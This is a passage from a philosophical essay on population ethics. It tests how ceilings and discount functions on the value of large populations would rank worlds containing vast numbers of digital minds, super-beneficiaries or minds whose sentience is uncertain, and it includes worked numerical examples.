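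In comments on his post about vagueness at the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, Theron Pummer suggests that we might still reject the Repugnant Conclusion if we could imagine such numbers properly. If he is right, that would support having some ceiling, but it wouldn't tell us where the ceiling should be. One of his readers remarks that people often confuse lives barely worth living with lives in absolute poverty. This would also distort a survey, because respondents would be judging lives at a different level from the one in the question.

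The professor is a better test because we know what such a life is like, but the trillion people around it are as hard to imagine as Z. The test also gives only a lower limit for s. To get an upper limit, we have to return to comparisons like the one between A and Z, where intuition is least reliable.

If nothing settles the value of s, perhaps it has no exact value. Suppose that any s from 10 billion to 10 trillion is acceptable, and that one population is definitely better than another only if it ranks higher on every acceptable s. Then A is definitely better than a trillion people at level 1, and than any number of people at level 0.09. Whether A is better than 5 trillion people at level 1 has no definite answer. This reasonably describes how unsure many of us are about such cases.

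However, it doesn't reconcile the two judgements that conflict under the exponential form. For every s, either adding the professor makes the vast and splendid future worse, or some population at level 1 is better than A. So it is definite that at least one of the judgements is false. Treating the judgement about the professor as certain would raise the bottom of the range to 2.35 trillion, which would make A definitely worse than 1.31 trillion people at level 1.

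Budolfson and Spears take a more practical approach. They suggest evaluating policies with a family of rankings and checking whether the recommendation changes, as economists who study climate policy already do with the rate at which they discount future welfare. In their family, value is

(equivalent level − c) × n^a,

where the equivalent level is the one that would make an equal population of the same size just as good. The number c is a critical level, and a runs from 0 for the average view to 1 for the total view. The family has no ceiling unless a is 0, so with c at zero it implies the Repugnant Conclusion everywhere else. Someone who favours a ceiling should test different values of s as well.

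Their main example is climate change. If it would reduce both average welfare and the number of future people, the average and total views both favour cutting emissions as fast as is politically possible, and so do the intermediate views. A larger but slightly worse-off future can be better even on the average view, because past people had harder lives. Suppose 120 billion people have already lived at level 1, and the future could contain either 100 billion people at level 10 or 200 billion at level 9. The overall average is about 5.1 with the smaller future and 6 with the larger one. Since the larger future also has more people, it is better on number-dampening with any s. This reasoning can't settle the comparison between A and Z, because A has the higher average and Z has more people.

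## Can the same functions rank very large numbers of digital minds?

Populations as large as Z might one day run on computers. Whoever runs a digital mind could make an enormous number of copies, and if the copies have welfare at all, each might have only a little.

Sebo (2023) argues in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* that humans may have more welfare on average than ants, but a large enough population of ants would have more pleasure in total. If we had to create either the humans or the ants, and everything else were equal, classical utilitarianism would favour the ants. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion and extends it to AI systems. He imagines a civilisation that spreads through space by building solar-powered networks of artificial minds. Each might be less likely to be sentient than a biological mind, and capable of less welfare, but their number could more than make up for that.

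Sebo accepts the conclusion in theory. He thinks we should expect even correct moral implications to seem implausible, because we are self-interested, prejudiced in favour of our own species and bad at thinking about large numbers. He would rather accept this implication than stop adding up welfare. In practice, he expects utilitarians to keep giving humans priority for now, because we don't know how to give insects good lives and because humanity must survive if anyone is to create happy minds in the far future. These practical reasons don't change the ranking.

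Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, doubt that such practical reasons will always lead back to moderate conclusions. They think Sebo's framework would permit a world in which humans work as janitors on a planet covered with server farms, which have a 1 per cent chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AI minds. But they defend only the conditional claim that if certain familiar principles are correct, humanity deserves much lower priority than it gets. They don't say whether readers should accept the principles along with this result, or reject the principles if they find the result absurd.

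It is very uncertain whether any present AI system has welfare. As Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, we don't know what consciousness is, which entities have it or how to test for it.

Discount functions suit readers who reject the principles, because under these functions welfare does not add up without limit. We can calculate whether they give the verdicts those readers want.

### Ten billion humans and 10¹⁵ digital minds

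The following calculation doesn't come from the literature. Ten billion humans live at level 100, as in A, and someone adds 10¹⁵ digital minds who all have good lives and don't affect any human. Number-dampening and rank-discounting from the worst life use the strongest discounts that pass the test of the happy professor. Rank-discounting from the best life uses the strongest discount that keeps everyone's weight within a factor of two in the professor's world. The values are comparable only within a row.

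| Ranking | Humans alone | With minds at level 1 | With minds at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 trillion | 1,001 trillion | 101 trillion |
| Number-dampening | 0.425 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rank-discounting from the worst life | 999 billion | 4.48 trillion | 448 billion |
| Rank-discounting from the best life | 997 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.16 trillion |

Under number-dampening, ten billion humans are far below the ceiling, so f is only 0.00425 and their value is 0.425. Adding 10¹⁵ minds raises f almost to 1, so the value of the mixed population is almost equal to its average level. That is about 1.00 if the minds are at level 1 and about 0.10 if they are at level 0.1. Adding minds at level 1 therefore counts as an improvement, but adding them at level 0.1 counts as a loss of about three quarters of the world's value, even though every added life is good and harms nobody. The addition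 counts as an improvement only if the minds are above about level 0.42.

Just below that line, whether adding minds makes the world better depends on how many are added. If they live at level 0.3, the first 2.2 trillion raise the value from 0.425 to about 0.458. Further minds lower it, and once there are more than about 6.5 trillion, the world counts as worse than with humans alone.

Hardly anyone will be satisfied with this ranking. It implies that a vast number of minds at level 1, with lives like those in Z, would more than double the world's value, which will disappoint people who wanted to protect humanity from being outweighed. It also implies that creating 10¹⁵ minds with slightly poorer but still good lives would be a disaster, which will trouble people who care about the minds.

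Rank-discounting from the worst life gives the same two verdicts and also reduces how much humans count. Every mind comes before every human in the ranking, and each one multiplies the humans' weights by b. With 10¹⁵ minds, the weight of every human shrinks by a factor of about 10⁹⁷. If all ten billion humans then fell from level 100 to level 50, a gain of 10⁻⁹⁷ units for each mind would more than make up for it. Number-dampening is fairer here because it counts a unit of welfare the same for everyone when the number of people is fixed. Each mind would have to gain 0.0005 units to offset the same loss.

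If lives are ranked from best to worst, the humans come first and keep their weight, and both additions count as improvements, but the digital minds get almost no weight. If the minds were at level 1 and 900 trillion of them lost almost all their welfare, the loss would be outweighed under the formula by a gain of a hundred-trillionth of a unit for one human. Discounting by rank always gives some lives less weight because they come last, and with 10¹⁵ digital minds in the ranking, those near the end get almost none.

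These calculations leave out the background population. If we include 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals with an average welfare of zero, adding the minds at level 0.1 changes from a loss to an improvement under number-dampening, because the average was already close to zero and the minds multiply it by about a hundred. Adding them is still a loss under rank-discounting from the worst life if every mammal is at exactly zero, because the mammals reduce all the other weights by the same factor.

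### Identical copies

Two people almost never have exactly the same lifetime welfare, but copies of a digital mind could, because they would have the same experiences if they received the same inputs. They would then be at the same quality level, so a separate ceiling on the value of each level would reduce their value more than anyone else's.

Suppose the ceiling for each level equals the full value of ten billion lives at that level. Then 10¹⁵ copies at level 1 are together worth at most ten billion, a hundred-thousandth of their total welfare. But their owner could raise their combined value almost 100,000 times by taking a different tiny amount of pleasure from each copy. The ceiling can be avoided in the same way with slightly different human lives.

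Shared ceilings don't have this fault, but they favour copies over variety. Forethought's proof starts with a world of many different lives, all very good, and raises everyone to the level of the best-off person. This is an improvement by the Pareto principle. The proof then replaces everyone with copies of the best-off person. The number of lives at each quality level stays the same, so the two worlds are equally good under any ranking that depends only on quality levels. The world of copies therefore ranks above the original, varied world. The proof applies to number-dampening and to rank-discounting in either direction. Separate ceilings avoid this result only by violating the Pareto principle.

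The Saturation View puts its ceilings on types of experience, and an experience's welfare is not part of its type, so changing a copy's welfare slightly wouldn't free it from the discount. In replies to comments on Forethought's proposal, MacAskill contrasts the view with the idea that identical experiences count only once. Under that idea, a copy with a different background colour would still add full value. On the Saturation View, an exact copy and a slightly altered one both add almost as much as the original did, and the discount becomes large only when there are very many similar experiences. This is much more sensible, since it's hard to see why changing a colour should matter so much.

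However, the view needs a measure of how similar any two experiences are. MacAskill describes the map of types and distances, for now, "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects that if theorists draw the map and adjust it to their own intuitions, they will get whatever results they want from the formula. It also argues that variety is valuable because people find out how to live well by living differently, so no one can calculate the best future in advance.

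The objection about fitting a theory to intuitions applies to most of population ethics, including every attempt to choose s. It is stronger here because we lack the relevant intuitions. We can judge that falling in love is unlike solving an equation, but we have no idea how similar two experiences are if no human could have either of them.

### How many minds are there?

To apply any discount function that depends on population size, we have to count the population. Counting bodies rarely gives the wrong number for humans, but digital minds are harder to count because it isn't clear whether two identical programs running at the same time have two sets of experiences or one.

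Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would add no suffering, and it would be hard to say what was wrong with doing it. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* appeals to a similar intuition. If we duplicated a mind, its history and its surroundings in a part of the universe too distant for the two to ever interact, we would double the number of minds.

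But Bostrom also argues that the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number. A computer that has unreliable parts, or does only some of its work in parallel, can produce a fraction of an additional experience. The exponential formula can handle fractions, but rank-discounting would need a rule for fractional ranks.

Even if we agreed on the number of experiences, we still wouldn't know which of them belong to the same life. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect there to be economic pressure to erase digital minds frequently and replace them with newer ones, which could lead to enormous numbers of very short lives. They add that it may be unclear whether a copy is a new person or another instance of the person it came from.

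Suppose a company runs each of 10¹² programs 1,000 times, wiping the program's memory at every restart. Each run contains 0.1 units of welfare. Ten billion humans at level 100 live alongside the programs. Without the programs, the world has a value of 0.425 on calibrated number-dampening.

| What counts as one life | Digital lives | Value on number-dampening |
|---|---|---|
| Each run | 10¹⁵ at level 0.1 | 0.10 |
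| Each program, through all its runs | 10¹² at level 100 | 35.0 |
| All the programs together | one at level 10¹⁴ | 43.0 |

The experiences are the same in all three cases, and the total view gives the same value each time. Under number-dampening, the company's work is a disaster on the first count and a great improvement on the other two. The verdict depends on whether wiping a program's memory ends a life, a question about personal identity that philosophers have not settled. The same difficulty arises if several minds merge into one or share memories.

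Running speed raises a related problem. A fast computer might fit a thousand years of experience into one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think that subjective time is the correct measure of how much someone gains from a longer life in such cases. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, notes that digital persons might live through far more subjective time than we do. If subjective time is the right measure, speeding up a mind raises its quality level without adding anyone to the population, so no ceiling on numbers applies. Measured by clock time, the same mind may count for only a thousandth as much.

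By default, the Saturation View adds up experiences rather than lives. This is an advantage for digital minds, because we can apply the view without knowing which runs belong to the same person. We still need to know how many experiences there are, including any fractions.

### A few minds with enormous welfare

The digital minds discussed so far have been numerous and have had poor lives. Shulman and Bostrom also describe "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare out of resources than any human can. Nozick's utility monster is the extreme case, and they list several ways digital minds might come close to it.

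Digital minds could run at high speed, and designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that make human pleasures fade. Designers might also create pleasures beyond any that humans can feel, and these could be as strong as our worst pains. Evolution has favored intense pains more than intense pleasures because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, whereas no single meal adds nearly as many.

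*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single mind that outweighs a human with a large number of minds that do so collectively. The distinction matters for discount functions because a ceiling on numbers limits only the second.

Suppose we add one mind at level 10¹² to the ten billion humans. On number-dampening, the average doubles and f hardly changes, so the mind adds as much value as all of humanity. Rank-discounting from the worst life ranks the mind last, but with the calibrated b its weight is still 99.8 per cent of the first-place weight. Rank-discounting from the best life ranks it first. All three therefore value the mind almost exactly as the total view does. A much stronger discount from the worst life, such as b at 1/2, would make the mind nearly worthless,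 but would do the same to almost all the humans.

A ceiling on value can also count against humans. On number-dampening, ten billion minds at level 100,000 have a value of about 425, while humans at level 100 can never have a total value above 100, however many of them there are. Compared with these minds, we have the poor lives. Sebo points out that a larger population of beings like us would look like a Repugnant Conclusion to a few much greater beings, and like a crowd of utility monsters to a vast number of much smaller ones.

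Number-dampening and rank-discounting from the worst life also both imply that adding happy humans to a population of such minds can make the world worse. If 10¹⁵ minds live at level 10,000, a new life must be at about that level to improve the world, so adding ten billion happy humans would make it slightly worse even if they used no resources.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get the rest. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. On number-dampening, it is about 99.999 per cent as good if giving up 0.01 per cent of the resources means creating 0.01 per cent fewer minds at level 10,000, because losing some minds from a population that large makes no difference to f. Number-dampening therefore ranks such a world higher without humans, but only slightly.

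Whether it would be better to create small minds or large ones depends partly on how welfare increases with the resources a mind uses. On the total view, vast numbers of tiny minds would be best if welfare grows more slowly than resource use, and a few giant minds would be best if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size turned out to be that of human minds.

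Discounting by numbers changes the result only when cost grows faster than welfare. Suppose a mind with twice the welfare costs four times as much, and the budget is fixed. On the total view, it's always better to divide the budget among more and smaller minds. Calibrated number-dampening stops at about 2.95 trillion minds, because beyond that point the fall in average welfare matters more than the increase in numbers. This is an improvement for anyone who dislikes filling the universe with minds that barely feel anything. But when welfare grows faster than cost, on both views it's best to put the entire budget into a single mind.

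To limit a single mind's effect on the ranking, we would have to cap how much one being's welfare can count, as Spears and Stefánsson considered doing for people in the wonderful future. The number of minds would then matter again. If a mind had twice as much welfare as the cap, dividing it into two minds at the cap would almost double its value, although total welfare would stay the same.

### When sentience is uncertain

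In most cases we won't know whether a digital mind has any welfare at all. *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, shows that this uncertainty does little to help the total view avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Yayflies are insects in a Ned Beauman novel, bred to feel nothing but joy. The post supposes that they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sentient and that, if they are, each has a millionth of the pleasure in a human life. It also supposes that for the cost of keeping one human alive, we could produce 100 million yayflies a day for 100,000 days. The post puts the expected pleasure at a thousand human lifetimes, although its figures multiply to ten thousand.

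Sebo calls an extreme version of this "Pascal's bugging". If there are enough microbes, utilitarianism combined with standard decision theory can require us to put them first, even if the chance that any of them is sentient is astronomically small. He mentions nematodes, microscopic worms with about 300 neurons, as candidates.

Number-dampening gives a very different answer about yayflies if humans already exist. If the insectarium's 10¹³ yayflies are sentient, adding them to ten billion humans at level 100 lowers the value from 0.425 to about 0.099, so a small chance that they are sentient is a reason not to breed them. This avoids the rebugnant conclusion, but only by counting the existence of blissful insects as bad. Similarly, if someone ran 10¹⁵ programs that would be at level 0.1 if they had welfare at all, it would be better if they felt nothing.

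The discount also requires a choice that the total view doesn't. We can calculate the discounted value of each possible outcome and then take the probability-weighted average, or we can apply the discount to the expected number of sentient minds. The next table shows both calculations for a group of digital minds with a 1 per cent chance of being sentient. The minds would live at level 1, and nobody else exists.

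| Minds, if they are sentient | Discount first, then average | Average first, then discount |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0.0035 | 0.0043 |
| 10¹⁵ | 0.0100 | 0.986 |

With 10¹² minds, discounting first and averaging first give values that differ by less than a quarter. With 10¹⁵, averaging first gives a value almost a hundred times as high. Discounting first limits the value of a 1 per cent chance to 1 per cent of the ceiling, whereas averaging first lets even a tiny chance reach almost the full ceiling once enough minds are involved. The ceiling therefore gives no protection against Pascal's bugging if we average first.

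The right method depends on whether our uncertainty is separate for each mind or shared between them. Suppose each of 10¹² minds had a separate 1 per cent chance of being sentient. Almost exactly ten billion would then be sentient, so both methods would give 0.0043. But doubts about digital minds are mostly shared. If one copy of a program has no welfare, the others have none either, and if silicon can't support consciousness, no program running on it is conscious. Either a great many of the minds will be sentient or none will, and ten billion is not a possible outcome. Discounting first is therefore the better method for copies, because it evaluates only outcomes that could occur.

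Suppose that on the planet of server farms, one billion humans at level 100 look after the machines, and that the hundred trillion minds, if they exist, are also at level 100. On the total view, this world is about 100 times as good in expectation as an ordinary world of ten billion humans at that level. On number-dampening, if we discount first, its expected value is about 1.04, compared with 0.425 for the ordinary world. The server farms still rank higher after discounting, but by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 100.

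If the chance that the farms host minds were below about 0.38 per cent, the ordinary world would instead be better, no matter how many minds at level 100 the farms might contain. On the total view, enough minds would make the farms better at any chance above zero. I think the most useful thing a ceiling does for digital minds is to stop their numbers alone from settling the matter, though we would still count machines that are unlikely to be sentient. The 0.38 per cent threshold is only as reliable as the value of s used to calculate it, and it would be lower for minds with better lives.

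### The value of a very large future

If the value of a large population has a ceiling, a good future might seem easy to achieve. With the calibrated s, f reaches 99 per cent of its limit at about 11 trillion people. A civilisation that spread through the galaxy would pass that number early on, and everyone after that would add almost nothing to f.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider how likely humanity is, if it survives, to reach a future close to the best possible one. They call a moral view easygoing if many different futures would be nearly the best, and fussy if few would. They conclude that most plausible views seem to be fussy, whether or not they place an upper bound on value.

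Number-dampening, for example, limits how much value numbers can add, but not how much quality can add. A future with 10¹⁵ humans at level 100 has a value of 100, while one with the same number of digital minds at level 10,000 has a value of 10,000. The human future has almost reached the maximum value for its quality level, but it still has only 1 per cent of the value of the digital one.

In the replies to comments on Forethought's proposal, MacAskill points out that, on the Saturation View, a future full of joyful and varied human lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it contained no AI or alien forms of life, because most types of experience would be missing. Filling the galaxy with people like us would therefore achieve little of the possible value, as would copying one happy program 10¹⁵ times.
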